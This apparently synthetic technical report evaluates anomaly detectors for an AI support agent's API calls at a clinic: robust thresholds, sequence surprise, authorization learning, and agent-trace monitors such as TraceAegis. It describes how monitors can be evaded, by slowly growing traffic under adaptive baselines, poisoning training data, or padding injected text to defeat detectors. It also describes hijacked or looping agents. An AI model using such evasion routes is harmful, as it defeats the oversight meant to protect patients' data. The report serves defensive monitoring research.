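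Estimating extreme quantiles takes a lot of data. In a baseline of 1,000 sessions, only one session lies beyond the 99.9% threshold, so one odd session can move it a long way.

A robust score needs fewer sessions. It measures how far a value lies from the median, relative to the typical spread:

$$z = \frac{0.6745\,(x-\text{median})}{\text{MAD}}, \qquad \text{MAD} = \text{median}\,\lvert x_i-\text{median}\rvert$$

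MAD stands for median absolute deviation. To calculate it, the clinic measures how far each session is from the median, in either direction, and takes the median of those distances. In a normal distribution the MAD is 0.6745 standard deviations, so the constant puts the score on the scale of standard deviations.

The clinic's sessions read a median of 2 patient records, with a MAD of 1. A session that reads 14 records therefore scores 0.6745 × 12 / 1, or about 8.1.

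The median is a better basis than the mean because a single extreme session can distort the mean. Suppose nine sessions read 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 14 records. The last session raises the mean to 3.4 and the standard deviation to 3.9, so a rule of three standard deviations above the mean would set the alert level at 15 and miss that session. The median is 2 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 1, and neither would change if the last session had read 4,000 records.

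A common cut-off for the robust score is 3.5, which would flag sessions that read eight records or more. If record counts were normally distributed, only about one in 4,300 would be that far above the median. They aren't, because they can't fall below zero and a parent booking for several children may legitimately produce a high count. The clinic should check how many ordinary sessions exceed 3.5 before adopting it.

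The score also fails when more than half of the values are identical, because the MAD is then zero and the formula divides by it. Most sessions probably have no errors, so this would happen with the error share. For such features, the clinic can use a quantile instead or set a minimum value for the MAD.

### Models of parameter values

Call counts ignore what the calls contain. In *Anomaly Detection of Web-based Attacks*, Kruegel and Vigna (2003) addressed this with what they believed was the first anomaly detector designed for attacks on web applications. It groups successful GET requests by the program that handles them, much as a modern monitor groups calls by endpoint, and learns six models for each program.

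| Model | What it learns |
|---|---|
| Length | The mean and variance of a parameter's length |
| Characters | How unevenly a parameter's characters are distributed |
| Structure | A grammar that can produce the observed values |
| Tokens | Whether the values come from a small fixed set |
| Presence | Which parameters appear together |
| Order | Which parameters come before others |

The length model uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any distribution can produce values far from its mean:

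$$p(l) = \frac{\sigma^2}{(l-\mu)^2}$$

Here l is the length of the new value, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of past lengths. Suppose the "fields" parameter of the clinic's patient lookup has a mean length of 8 characters and a variance of 9. A value with 38 characters has a p of 9/900, or 0.01, so its length is very unusual. But "all", the value that returns the whole medical record, has three characters and a p of 9/25, or 0.36.

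The token model can catch "all". During training it checks whether a parameter keeps producing new values or mostly repeats old ones. If the values mostly repeat, it stores the set and afterwards returns 1 for a known value and 0 for a new one. The detector combines the models in a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_m w_m\,(1-p_m)$$

If the clinic used only these two models with weights of 0.5, "all" would score 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.82. Kruegel and Vigna set the threshold 10% above the highest score in training. If that score were 0.60, the threshold would be 0.66 and the detector would flag the call.

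The researchers trained the models on the first 1,000 requests to each program and tested them on logs from Google and from universities in Santa Barbara and Vienna. The false positive rates were 0.04% at Google, 0.07% in Santa Barbara and 0.02% in Vienna. With Google's volume of traffic, this meant 4,944 false alerts a day, compared with about two a day in Vienna. The detector also caught the Code Red worm and all eleven published exploits it was tested on. Catching all twelve attacks is still consistent with missing up to 22% of similar ones.

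These attacks mostly left visible traces, such as very long strings or repeated dots and slashes, but an agent that looks up patient 4812 instead of 4821 leaves no such trace. The presence and order models also assume that a fixed program writes the requests and so includes the same parameters in the same order. This is true of the clinic's "book a check-up" tool, but not of an agent with a general HTTP tool.

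### How much agents vary from run to run

The more an agent's normal behaviour varies, the looser its baseline has to be. Two studies from 2026 measured this variation. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models on 19 office tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or finding a contact's email address. Each model tried each task ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs.

The choice and order of tools scored 0.87 for similarity between runs of the same task, where 1 means identical, and the arguments the model passed to the tools scored 0.69. The argument score is the number of matching arguments divided by the number of distinct arguments across both calls, so two calls with four arguments each that agree on three score 3/5, or 0.6. Tasks with vague requests, such as "help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", scored 0.52 on arguments, compared with 0.72 for the others. Patients'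 requests to the clinic are probably similarly vague.

The results suggest that a baseline can be tighter for the set of endpoints an agent uses than for the exact parameters it sends. Yagubyan calls the variation in arguments benign because it did not predict whether the agent completed its task. That is reassuring for date formats and search terms, but the study did not measure harm to third parties. A change in one argument could cause such harm, for example by selecting patient 4812 instead of patient 4821.

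In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required searching a set of documents. On average, ten identical runs produced between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model. The shortest run took an average of 22% fewer steps than the longest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 65% fewer for Llama 3.1 70B. A limit on calls per session that suits one model could be much too tight for the other.

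Neither study observed a live API. In both, a repeated request always returned the same reply. A real booking system has timeouts and a diary that fills up during the day, so the clinic's agent may behave less consistently. Both studies also used models that are no longer current. Newer ones might be more consistent, but Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, which includes consistency between runs.

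### Fixed rules and learned models in Apigee

Apigee, Google Cloud's product for managing APIs, combines both kinds of detection. Google Cloud's documentation lists six fixed rules:

| Rule | What triggers it | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Brute Guessor | A high share of error responses | 24 hours |
| Flooder | A high share of traffic from one address | 5 minutes |
| OAuth Abuser | Many OAuth sessions with few user agents | 24 hours |
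| Robot Abuser | Many 403 responses | 24 hours |
| Static Content Scraper | A high share of reply data going to one address | 5 minutes |
| TorListRule | An address where traffic leaves the Tor anonymity network | None given |

The documentation doesn't define "high share". Two further rules use machine learning. One looks for scraping, the systematic extraction of data through an API. The other, Advanced Anomaly Detection, learns from traffic volume, error rates, request sizes, response times and locations, and flags the network addresses behind a significant shift. Google Cloud keeps the details secret so that attackers can't exploit them.

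Since June 2025, Apigee's anomaly model has trained only on each customer's own traffic, according to Google Cloud's *Apigee Advanced API Security release notes*. It therefore works only if the customer agrees to this training, according to *Abuse detection*. The model needs at least two weeks of traffic history, and Google Cloud advises new customers to be cautious about acting on its results until they have twelve weeks of history. The model can allow for holiday traffic only if the history includes the same holiday in an earlier year.

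Apigee's rules would help the clinic against an outsider who guesses at endpoints, but they are poorly suited to catching a misbehaving agent. An agent with a valid credential receives few 403s. The learned model works on a whole environment (a group of APIs that Apigee runs together). The agent makes about 300 patient lookups a day, so a session that reads 14 records instead of 2 raises that day's lookups by only 4%. None of the listed rules counts distinct records per session, the feature on which that session scored 8.1, so the clinic would have to add that check itself.

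Customers can also exclude trusted addresses from incident reports. If the clinic excluded its server's address to stop alerts about the nightly script, it would also exclude the support agent if both ran on that server.

### Agents with no history

A new agent can cause trouble on its first day, before any baseline exists. Akamai states that most of its algorithms need two to seven days of learning, and Apigee's model needs longer. Until the learning period ends, the clinic has to base its definition of normal calls on another source.

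The first source is peers. Suppose other clinics' support agents read a median of 6 records per session, with a MAD of 3, because they also handle referrals. Against that baseline, a session that reads 14 records scores only 1.8 and triggers no alert. The clinic can limit this loss by moving gradually from the peers' threshold to the agent's own:

$$\theta = \frac{n\,\theta_{\text{own}} + k\,\theta_{\text{peers}}}{n+k}$$

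Here n is the number of sessions so far, and k is the number of sessions that the peers' evidence counts as. With a cut-off of 3.5, the peers' threshold is 21.6 records and the agent's own threshold will settle at about 7.2. If k is 100, the combined threshold drops below 14 after roughly 110 sessions, which the clinic's agent handles on its first day.

In *Effective Anomaly Detection with Scarce Training Data*, Robertson, Maggi and colleagues (2010) borrowed models of parameters rather than callers. Most requests to a website go to a few popular pages, so the other pages get too little traffic to learn from. Their software builds a rough profile of a parameter from a few requests, finds the most similar rough profile in a library from other websites, and uses the fully trained profile paired with that match. A new date parameter, for instance, would get a profile learned from dates on other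 websites.

Robertson and colleagues tested this on 55 million requests, to which they added 100,000 attacks. With 64 requests per parameter, borrowed profiles detected more than 91% of the attacks at a false positive rate below 0.2%. Profiles trained on a single request, without borrowing, detected 67.5% at a false positive rate of about 5%. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of borrowing, because the number of requests also rose from 1 to 64. The researchers don't report results for 64 requests without borrowing.

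A borrowed profile also lacks local limits. The clinic only takes bookings for the next three months, but a date profile from another business might accept a date two years away.

The agent's declared tools are a second source for the baseline. They show which endpoints the agent should need, so the clinic can flag a call to any other endpoint from the first minute. However, they don't include normal call volumes, and a tool's description may not match its code. Shi and colleagues found a mismatch in about one tool in ten.

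Test runs can supply some of the missing numbers. Yagubyan suggests running an agent several times on each type of task and using the results as a reference for later sessions. Even if an agent never reads a second patient's record in ten runs, the 95% upper bound on how often it would do so is still 26% of runs. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 runs without such a read. Test runs may also make the agent look more consistent than it will be in service, because staff tend to write clearer requests than patients do.

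### Updates that change normal behaviour

A baseline can become wrong as soon as the clinic changes the agent's model, prompt or tools. In Mehta's document searches, runs averaged between 4.2 and 5.4 steps, depending on the model. On a set of programming tasks, the average length of a run differed by a factor of about eight between models. Replacing the model might therefore change the number of calls slightly or severalfold, depending on the task.

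*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, describes one attempt to measure such changes. Rath's Agent Stability Index scores "agent drift" on twelve dimensions, including how consistently an agent orders its tool calls.

Hirschberg recommends comparing each shift with the record of recent updates. A change in the rate or mix of calls on the day of a new prompt is probably legitimate, while the same change on a day with no update deserves attention. The type of change also has to fit the type of update. In one of his examples, an agent starts using a new access role two hours after a prompt revision. He would still investigate, because a new prompt doesn't normally require new permissions. By the same logic, a new prompt could explain longer sessions at the clinic but not a first call to GET /v1/export. Hirschberg offers no measurements of how well these checks work.

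### Baselines that adapt too much

The obvious way to follow legitimate change is to keep updating the baseline. Suppose the clinic's detector raises an alarm when a day's patient lookups exceed 1.5 times the mean of the previous seven days. If lookups grow by 5% a day, they double in about 14 days, yet each day's ratio to the trailing mean stays the same:

$$\frac{x_t}{\frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}x_{t-i}} = \frac{7\times 0.05}{1-1.05^{-7}} \approx 1.21$$

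Growth at this rate never triggers the alarm, however long it continues. Someone who increased the agent's lookups this way from the usual 300 a day would make more than 5,000 extra lookups in 22 days, enough to copy every patient's record. Growth would have to exceed about 11% a day to reach the alarm level.

An attack can also enter the baseline during training. Suppose 20 of the clinic's 10,000 training sessions were harmful and each read 50 records. The ten highest sessions set the 99.9% quantile, and all ten are harmful, so the threshold becomes 50 and later sessions like them are not flagged. The median and MAD would hardly change. Kruegel and Vigna's threshold is even more vulnerable, because a single malicious request can set the highest training score. Kruegel and Vigna assumed that their training data contained no attacks.

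Robertson and colleagues describe an earlier method for cleaning the data, which trains many small models on separate slices and combines their votes to decide which requests look abnormal. This should work for a brief attack but not for one present in every slice.

Akamai's software learns a new pattern only after the pattern has persisted for a certain time across a minimum number of users, so a single attacker would find it hard to shift the baseline. But if the software counts the clinic's agent as one user, legitimate changes in the agent's behaviour may never reach that minimum.

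#### Fixed reference periods

The clinic can compare each day with a week that staff have reviewed and approved, instead of with the last seven days. The 5% daily growth would then trigger the alarm on the ninth day, after about 770 extra lookups. However, staff would have to update the approved week regularly. If the clinic's business grew by 5% a month, its lookups would pass the same limit in the ninth month even though nothing was wrong. Staff would then have to approve a new week, and if they did so carelessly, they could include an attack in the baseline.

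#### Versioned baselines

Keeping a separate baseline for each combination of model, prompt and tools prevents an update from distorting the old baseline. But each new baseline starts with little data. If the clinic needs 1,000 sessions before it trusts a baseline, it has to wait three days for the agent to produce them. If updates were weekly, the clinic would have no trusted baseline for three days of every week.

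Testing both versions on the same tasks before release can shorten the gap. Rabanser and colleagues compare how often each type of action occurs in different runs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The clinic could compare the old and new versions in the same way, and carry over more of the old baseline when the difference is small. The clinic can't do this for an outside assistant whose operator changes the model without telling anyone.

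#### Absolute caps

A cap is a limit that stays the same when traffic changes, such as 20 records per session or 600 patient lookups a day. The clinic needs both, because with only the session cap, 333 daily sessions of 20 records each could make 6,660 lookups. Caps also start protecting a new agent on its first day.

The drawback is that someone has to choose the cap. A cap of 600 lookups a day allows 300 above normal, enough to copy all 5,000 records in 17 days, while a cap of 350 might turn patients away on a busy Monday. The choice is easier for dangerous endpoints that the agent has no reason to use, such as GET /v1/export, where the cap can be zero.

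## Detecting abnormal sequences and access to other people's data

A session can stay within every threshold and cap and still go wrong. Suppose the clinic's agent lists the free slots with GET /appointments, books one with POST /appointments, and then lists the slots again. It has permission for all three calls and makes each kind hundreds of times a day. But this time it didn't open the patient's record before booking, as it normally does. An agent stuck in this loop could fill the month's diary with calls that each look ordinary. In another session, the agent might make the usual calls in the usual order but open the wrong patient's record.

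To detect a loop, a monitor needs a model of the normal order of calls. It also needs evidence of which records each caller may open, so that it can detect access to the wrong one.

### How surprising a call is

A sequence model estimates the probability of each call given the calls before it. The surprise of a call is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$s_t = -\log P(c_t \mid c_1, \ldots, c_{t-1})$$

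Here c_t is the call at step t. A call that always comes next has a surprise of 0, and surprise rises as the call becomes less likely. The simplest model uses only the previous call and estimates the probabilities by counting. If the agent called GET /appointments 10,000 times during training and opened a patient's record immediately after 5,000 of those calls, the estimated probability of that step is 0.5.

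The table compares a usual booking with one pass of the loop, using natural logarithms. The probability in the first row is the share of sessions that start with GET /appointments.

| Usual booking | P | Surprise | Booking without a lookup | P | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GET /appointments | 0.6 | 0.51 | GET /appointments | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| GET /patients/{id} | 0.5 | 0.69 | POST /appointments | 0.01 | 4.61 |
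| POST /appointments | 0.4 | 0.92 | GET /appointments | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| Mean | | 0.71 | Mean | | 2.01 |

The clinic could use a quantile to set a threshold on the mean surprise, as it does for other features. It should also track the highest surprise in each session, because one odd call barely changes the mean of a long session. For example, if 29 calls have an average surprise of 0.71 and one has a surprise of 4.61, the session's mean is only 0.84.

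Steps that never occurred in training have an estimated probability of zero and therefore infinite surprise. A common fix is to add one to every count. After GET /appointments, the agent can call any of four endpoints or end the session, so there are five possible next steps. With 10,000 observations, a first call to GET /v1/export would have a probability of 1/10,005 and a surprise of 9.2. With only 100 observations, its surprise would be 4.7, barely above that of the booking without a lookup, so a baseline built from so few observations can't distinguish a rare step from an unprecedented one.

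A model that uses only the previous call also doesn't track how often a call has been repeated. Suppose the agent follows one patient lookup with another 30% of the time, because parents book for several children. Each further lookup then has a surprise of 1.2, whether it is the second or the fortieth. Counting distinct records detects a long run of lookups much more easily.

Finally, because the model works on path templates, a booking that opens the wrong patient's record scores the same 0.71 as a correct one.

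### Which caller may open which record

To detect requests for the wrong person's record, the monitor needs a second signal, which is who requests which record. The simplest monitor stores every pair of caller and record from past traffic and flags new pairs. This fails if the log identifies only the agent as the caller, because the agent will eventually have opened all 5,000 records, so no pair will be new. Delegated tokens name the patient as well as the agent, so the monitor can store pairs of patient and record instead.

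It is harder to decide which past calls show that access was allowed. *AuthProbe* (2026), a paper on testing recruitment APIs, counts a read as allowed if the API's own list for that caller includes the object. For example, if the clinic added an endpoint listing a patient's own bookings, the patient would be entitled to open every booking on the list.

A successful reply is much weaker evidence. If access control is broken, a monitor that learns permissions from successful replies will also learn to treat violations as permitted. A 200 status code doesn't prove a leak either. *AuthProbe* points out that some APIs refuse a request with a success code and a generic message, so a tester has to check that the reply contains the other person's data.

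*Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (Lin, Cheng and Mao, 2026) describes a monitor that learns permissions from live traffic without access to the application's code or rules. The monitor builds on the framework in *A Non-Intrusive Traffic Analysis Framework for Authorization Risk Detection and Coordinated Response* (2026), which recorded evidence only as yes or no. The new monitor keeps a separate entry for each combination of caller, object and action, so permission to read a booking doesn't imply permission to delete it.

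The strength of the evidence depends on its source. It counts in favour of access if the caller created the object or if the object appears in a list limited to that caller. An explicit refusal counts against it. A successful reply from the object's own endpoint is provisional, and an appearance in public search results is ambiguous. Each piece of evidence has a weight between 0 and 1 that fades with time. Because one reply can mention the same object several times, the monitor groups evidence by origin and uses only the largest weight from each group, w:

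$$c = 1-\prod_{G}(1-w_G)$$

If patient 4821 creates a booking (weight 0.7) and the booking later appears in the patient's own list (weight 0.6), the support is 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88. The monitor confirms a permission only if the support is high enough, the support comes from at least two independent groups, and there is little contrary evidence.

On 64,400 synthetic requests, the system caught every violation and never learned an unauthorised permission. When Lin and colleagues removed either the independence rule or the quarantine for suspicious evidence, 100% of unauthorised relations entered the learned permissions. But this caution led to a false positive rate of 33.65%. The F1 score was 56.63%, which at full recall implies a precision of about 40%. At the same false positive rate, the clinic's 9,000 monthly lookups would produce about 3,000 false alarms. Many would probably be legitimate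 first visits to a record, for which the monitor has no history.

For its own API, the clinic would do better to check each request against the patient named in the token. It would only need to add a list of parents and carers who may open someone else's record. Learned relations make more sense for bought software whose rules the clinic can't read.

### Learning sequences from simulated attacks

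BacAlarm, the system by Yang and colleagues whose endpoint extraction was described earlier, looks for broken access control in whole sequences of calls. In their motivating example, a user named Bob steals other users' session cookies and tries them on several endpoints. One attempt gives him access to Alice's data. He then makes harmless calls with his own cookie to blend in. His request for Alice's data looks like one Alice might have sent, but the sequence shows him switching between identities and making requests in an odd order.

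Training such a detector requires labelled attacks, which privacy law and research ethics make difficult to collect from real users. Yang and colleagues therefore simulated them with DeepSeek-R1, a language model. In each round, their software randomly assigns the model an honest or a malicious role. The model describes what the user wants to do, the software finds related endpoints, and the model writes a sequence of requests. The software then sends these requests to a running copy of the application and drops any that it identifies as hallucinated. For each application, the method produced 500 sequences in 9 to 11 hours and cost less than $4.

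The detector calculates three groups of features from each sequence. The first contains 13 simple measures, such as the number of distinct paths and how often the same path occurs twice in a row. The second is the surprise of the sequence. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, estimates the probability of each call from all the earlier ones. The detector then takes a weighted mean over the T calls:

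$$S = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t\, e^{t/T}}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} e^{t/T}}$$

Yang and colleagues give later calls more weight because, they say, a user's intent becomes clearer towards the end of a session. A three-call session with surprises of 0.51, 0.92 and 4.61 has an S of 2.48. If the call with 4.61 comes first instead, S is 1.64. This weighting is questionable for their own example, because Bob ends with harmless calls, which would get the largest weights.

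The remaining features measure entropy, or how varied the sequence is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here p_i is the share of calls with a given value, such as a response code of 403. The entropy of the response codes is 0 if all eight calls in a session return 200, and 1 if four return 200 and four return 403. The detector calculates the same quantity for HTTP methods and paths, and for the pairs of values in neighbouring calls.

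Two models then estimate the probability of a violation. CatBoost, the decision-tree library that Cloudflare used for endpoint discovery, works well on tables of counts, while a small neural network is better suited to the sequence features. A third component, the gate, sets each model's weight for each sequence. If CatBoost returns 0.9 with a weight of 0.7 and the neural network returns 0.4 with a weight of 0.3, the combined estimate is 0.75.

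For the test, experts made requests by hand to eight sets of endpoints, five from Humhub and three from Memos, the two applications in the extraction test. Of the 45,765 requests, 29% were violations. BacAlarm's average F1 on violations was 81.6%. A method that learned relations between users and resources from past logs averaged 26.3%, and it flagged every sequence in two of the sets.

The average hides large differences between endpoint sets, and BacAlarm's advantage is that it rarely scores very low. On one set from the program Memos, an older detector called BACAD scored 95.8% and BacAlarm 76.5%. On another Memos set, BACAD scored 17.2% and BacAlarm 74.2%.

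The next table shows how much the training data and the sequence features (surprise and entropy) matter.

| Training | F1 on Humhub | F1 on Memos |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated traffic | 84% | 78% |
| Simulated traffic, no sequence features | 30% | 69% |
| Manually created traffic | 91% | 90% |

Removing the sequence features lowers performance by 53.6 points on Humhub but only 9.5 on Memos, so their value depends heavily on the application. Yang and colleagues warn that the last row makes manual data look better than it is, because they split the data at random, which put attacks on the same vulnerability in both the training and the test sets.

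In an analysis of BacAlarm's features, several of the most influential ones describe response codes, including the pattern of 403s. Bob produces such patterns because he has to try several requests before one succeeds. This is a problem when monitoring agents, because the clinic's agent can read the wrong record without a single refusal. BacAlarm's sequences also came from people and simulated users of two web applications, and nobody has shown that its scores carry over to agents.

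### Sequences in encrypted traffic

A monitor that has only mirrored packets can't read the paths or response codes that BacAlarm uses. In *BLADE*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2025) try to recognise abnormal sequences from the size, timing and control flags of packets. Their unit of analysis is the flow, a single TCP connection between a client and a server.

BLADE trains only on normal traffic. Its autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, learns to reproduce the packet pattern of ordinary flows but reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly. The system scores each type of reconstruction error by the negative natural logarithm of the share of training flows with a larger error, so larger errors score higher. If only 1% of the training flows had a larger error, the score is 4.61.

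BLADE also sorts the compressed flows into clusters. A cluster might correspond to logging in or posting a comment, but BLADE identifies it only by a number. It then takes 50 consecutive flows from one user and passes their times, cluster numbers and anomaly scores to a second network. A final classifier draws a boundary around the normal results and flags anything outside it. Without the cluster numbers, F1 falls from 0.97 to 0.53, so detection depends on the kinds of operation as well as how odd each flow looks.

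Dong and colleagues asked ten volunteers to use a test blog and then attacked it themselves. BLADE's average F1 was 0.973 on the blog data and 0.980 on CIC-IDS2017, a public collection of normal and malicious network traffic. The public data contains no attacks that are visible only across several flows, so the evidence that BLADE detects them comes only from three attacks on the blog: data harvesting, abuse of active sessions, and bulk actions by bots.

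The figures for these three attacks are suspicious because each attack has the same precision, recall and F1, to four decimal places, as a different attack in the CIC-IDS2017 results. For example, the figures for data harvesting on the blog match those for denial of service in CIC-IDS2017. The most likely explanation is a copying error. The results most relevant here are in doubt until Dong and colleagues correct or explain them.

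BLADE is also a poor fit for the clinic's traffic. It treats one network address as one user, but the agent serves every patient from the same address. A booking takes three calls, which may all travel over one connection, so a window of 50 flows could mix dozens of patients. The packets for patient 4812 would usually look much like those for patient 4821. The method is more promising for detecting bulk copying by an outside caller whose traffic the owner can't decrypt.

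### The order and meaning of an agent's tool calls

TraceAegis, from Liu and colleagues, is the only one of the three systems that its developers tested on AI agents. It reads each tool's inputs and outputs from gateway logs and doesn't need the prompt or the model's reasoning. The main test agent follows a fixed process of turning a patient's symptoms into keywords, using a triage tool to find which hospital departments to visit, and fetching a checklist from each department.

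The system learns this process from normal runs in three steps:

1. It arranges the tools in levels. A tool starts at the earliest position it had in any run, and the software adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all runs. The keyword tool ends up on level 1, the triage tool on level 2 and the department tools on level 3.
2. It splits each run into units with one tool per level. A visit to orthopaedics and then psychiatry becomes two units, one for each department, so the order of the departments no longer matters.
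3. A language model writes a rule for each unit and merges similar rules. From runs with knee pain and arm pain, it might produce a rule that either symptom can lead to orthopaedics.

TraceAegis splits each new run in the same way and flags it if any unit is new. If all the units are familiar, a language model checks whether the inputs and outputs satisfy the rules. A referral to psychiatry for back pain, for example, has a familiar structure but fails this check.

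Removing the levels lowers F1 more than removing the rules. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, F1 on the clinic agent was 0.965 for the full system, 0.908 without the rules and 0.756 without the levels. Without the levels, the language model tends to mix several departments into one muddled rule.

Liu and colleagues also tested an agent that submits purchase requests. For each agent, half of the 300 abnormal runs had unfamiliar sequences, and the other half had familiar sequences but the wrong content. The table shows how many of the 150 runs of each kind TraceAegis caught, and how many the same language model caught working alone.

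| Abnormal runs | TraceAegis | DeepSeek-V3 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic, unfamiliar sequence | 141 | 120 |
| Clinic, wrong content | 148 | 113 |
| Purchasing, unfamiliar sequence | 150 | 143 |
| Purchasing, wrong content | 130 | 84 |

The F1 for purchasing was 0.932. The paper's introduction reverses the scores, giving 0.93 for healthcare and 0.96 for purchasing, but the detailed counts support the order used here. TraceAegis scored lower with Gemma-3-27B, a smaller language model, reaching 0.814 on the clinic agent and 0.739 on purchasing.

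In a separate test inside a technology company, TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences from an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. In one attack, a planted configuration file made the agent write its report before it had checked its findings. Liu and colleagues give no false positive rate for this test, so it's unclear how much harmless work the system would have interrupted.

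The structural check raises an alert for even one new unit, so an agent's first legitimate use of a new tool would trigger it. The prompt for the content check instructs the model to accept two sets of conditions if at least one pair of items matches, and to ignore extra or missing items. An agent could therefore add an improper item to a proper request and still pass. New training runs can add relations between tools but never remove them, so an attack in the training data would permanently widen what counts as normal.

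The abnormal content in these tests consisted of mistakes such as a wrong department or purchasing division, and included no lookup of another patient's record. The clinic could give TraceAegis a rule that the patient numbers must match, but the plain comparison with the token would do the same job with less work.

### Steps missing from a session

Traceable's *Intent Anomaly Detection* documents a commercial detector based on a narrower idea, that automated abuse often skips steps. The detector builds its baseline around one protected endpoint, such as a login or a payment. It uses seven days of traffic by default and typically looks at the calls within ten minutes before and after each call to that endpoint. If another endpoint appears in at least half of the past sessions, the detector counts it as an expected step.

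The detector then makes three checks. The first looks for sessions that call the protected endpoint without any of the expected steps. The second looks for sessions that skip particular steps, such as the email check during registration. By default, the detector treats this as a pattern only when at least ten sessions skip the same step. The third groups sessions by features such as call durations and the number of uncommon endpoints, and looks for groups that are new or growing unusually fast.

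If the clinic protected POST /appointments, the expected steps would include GET /patients/{id}, and the detector could catch the booking loop after enough sessions had skipped that lookup. But a single looping session could fill the diary before nine others had skipped it too. The detector would also miss a session that opened the wrong patient's record, because no step would be missing.

Detection also depends on how the product groups calls into sessions. Traceable can link calls by network address and User-Agent, by cookies and tokens, or by values inside the requests, such as account numbers. The clinic's agent uses one address for everyone and handles about 33 sessions an hour, so a 20-minute window around a booking contains calls from about 11 sessions. If the product linked them by address, another patient's lookup could hide a missing one. The clinic would do better to link calls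 by the random identifier that its agent adds to each request.

An update to the agent could cause the opposite error. Suppose a new version gets the patient's details from the token and no longer needs the lookup. After ten sessions, or about 18 minutes, the detector could flag every booking. If it uses a rolling seven-day history, the lookup drops below 50% of past sessions after about three and a half days and stops being an expected step. An attacker who could produce most of the sessions for long enough could remove a step from the baseline in the same way.

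Traceable recommends running the detector in monitoring mode before letting it block anything. The company publishes no recall or false positive rate, so a buyer has to measure both during monitoring.

### Rare attacks, unfamiliar tools and new routes

The published scores come from tests with a far higher proportion of attacks than the clinic would have. BLADE's test on the blog used all 2,480 malicious samples but only 30% of the normal ones, so about 41% of the test was malicious. TraceAegis's scores are consistent with a test of about 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs, which suggests that Liu and colleagues used the other 1,000 of their 1,300 normal runs for training. If so, TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 10 of the 300 normal runs on the clinic agent, or 3.3%. At the same rates, the clinic's 10,000 sessions, 20 of them harmful, would produce about 19 correct alerts and 333 false ones.

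Later detectors have similar gaps. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.88 to 0.94 on synthetic data and a latency of 32 milliseconds, fast enough to check an agent while it works. *TrajAD* (2026) trains a language model to find the step where a run goes wrong, so that software can stop the agent before the next step. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites a detector that was trained on 35,000 synthetic runs and flagged 66.7% of harmless runs.

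Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations, including those of TraceAegis, *Trajectory Guard* and *TrajAD*. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. To find out how much the share matters, Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic agent runs. They measured each detector's AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless run, and is 0.5 for guessing.

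A simple detector that combined tool counts with features such as run length reached an AUROC of 0.879. But if 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each correct one. A neural network given the sequence of tools reached a precision of 24% but detected only 68% of the attacks.

The sequence model's advantage disappeared when the tools changed. Abbasi and colleagues hid a growing share of the tool names at test time, as if the agent had been given new tools. Once about half the tool calls were unfamiliar, the model ranked runs no better than the simpler detector. With every name hidden, its false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Its training data had contained no unknown tools, so its response to one was arbitrary. Hiding a fifth of the names during training largely solved this and kept the false positive rate between 5% and 7%. A clinic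 that trains its own sequence model should do the same before it adds tools to its agent.

Detectors trained on AgentDrift did worse on a different benchmark. None beat guessing on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a widely used test of attacks on agents, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52. The same types of detector reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so the runs contained usable signals. But many of those signals came from how researchers had built the benchmarks. In AgentDojo, a rule that searched for five fixed attack phrases had an AUROC of 0.998. In AgentDrift, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless training runs and 5% of the attacked ones.

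Attackers can exploit such accidental clues. The detectors trained on AgentDrift relied partly on the length of tool replies, which an attacker can change by planting longer text in them. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text cut the simple detector's recall from 77% to 3% and the sequence model's from 68% to zero. Abbasi and colleagues did not test whether the longer attacks would still have fooled the agent.

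One system, AlignmentCheck, did transfer. This released monitor gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, and it had an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo without training on either benchmark. Its developers had already evaluated its prompt on AgentDojo, so this result may be inflated. With an open language model, its precision at a 2% attack rate would still be only about 10%. It also needs the user's request, which the owner of an outside API usually doesn't have.

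Agents that find new but legitimate routes are harder to test for. Suppose an update makes the clinic's agent open the patient's record to find the preferred doctor before it looks for a slot and books it. The session still includes every necessary step and harms nobody. But POST /appointments now comes straight after GET /appointments, a step with a probability of 0.01, so its surprise is 4.61, the same as for the step in the booking loop. A model that uses the whole history could tell the two apart, but only if its training data contained sessions in the new order. TraceAegis's levels help if normal runs have already included both orders, but its test agents followed largely fixed processes.

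The closest measurement comes from AgentDrift, which includes "hard negatives", or harmless runs that resemble attacks. The simple detector flagged 39% of the hard negatives, compared with 12% of ordinary harmless runs. If an agent often improvises, more of its harmless sessions would probably resemble attacks and be flagged at the higher rate.

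## Alert volume, thresholds and response

Every flagged session takes time to review, and when harmful sessions are rare, most of that time is spent on harmless ones. A detector with an excellent test score can therefore be useless as an alarm. BacAlarm is a good example because Yang and colleagues also tested it alongside the access controls built into two applications.

### Precision when harm is rare

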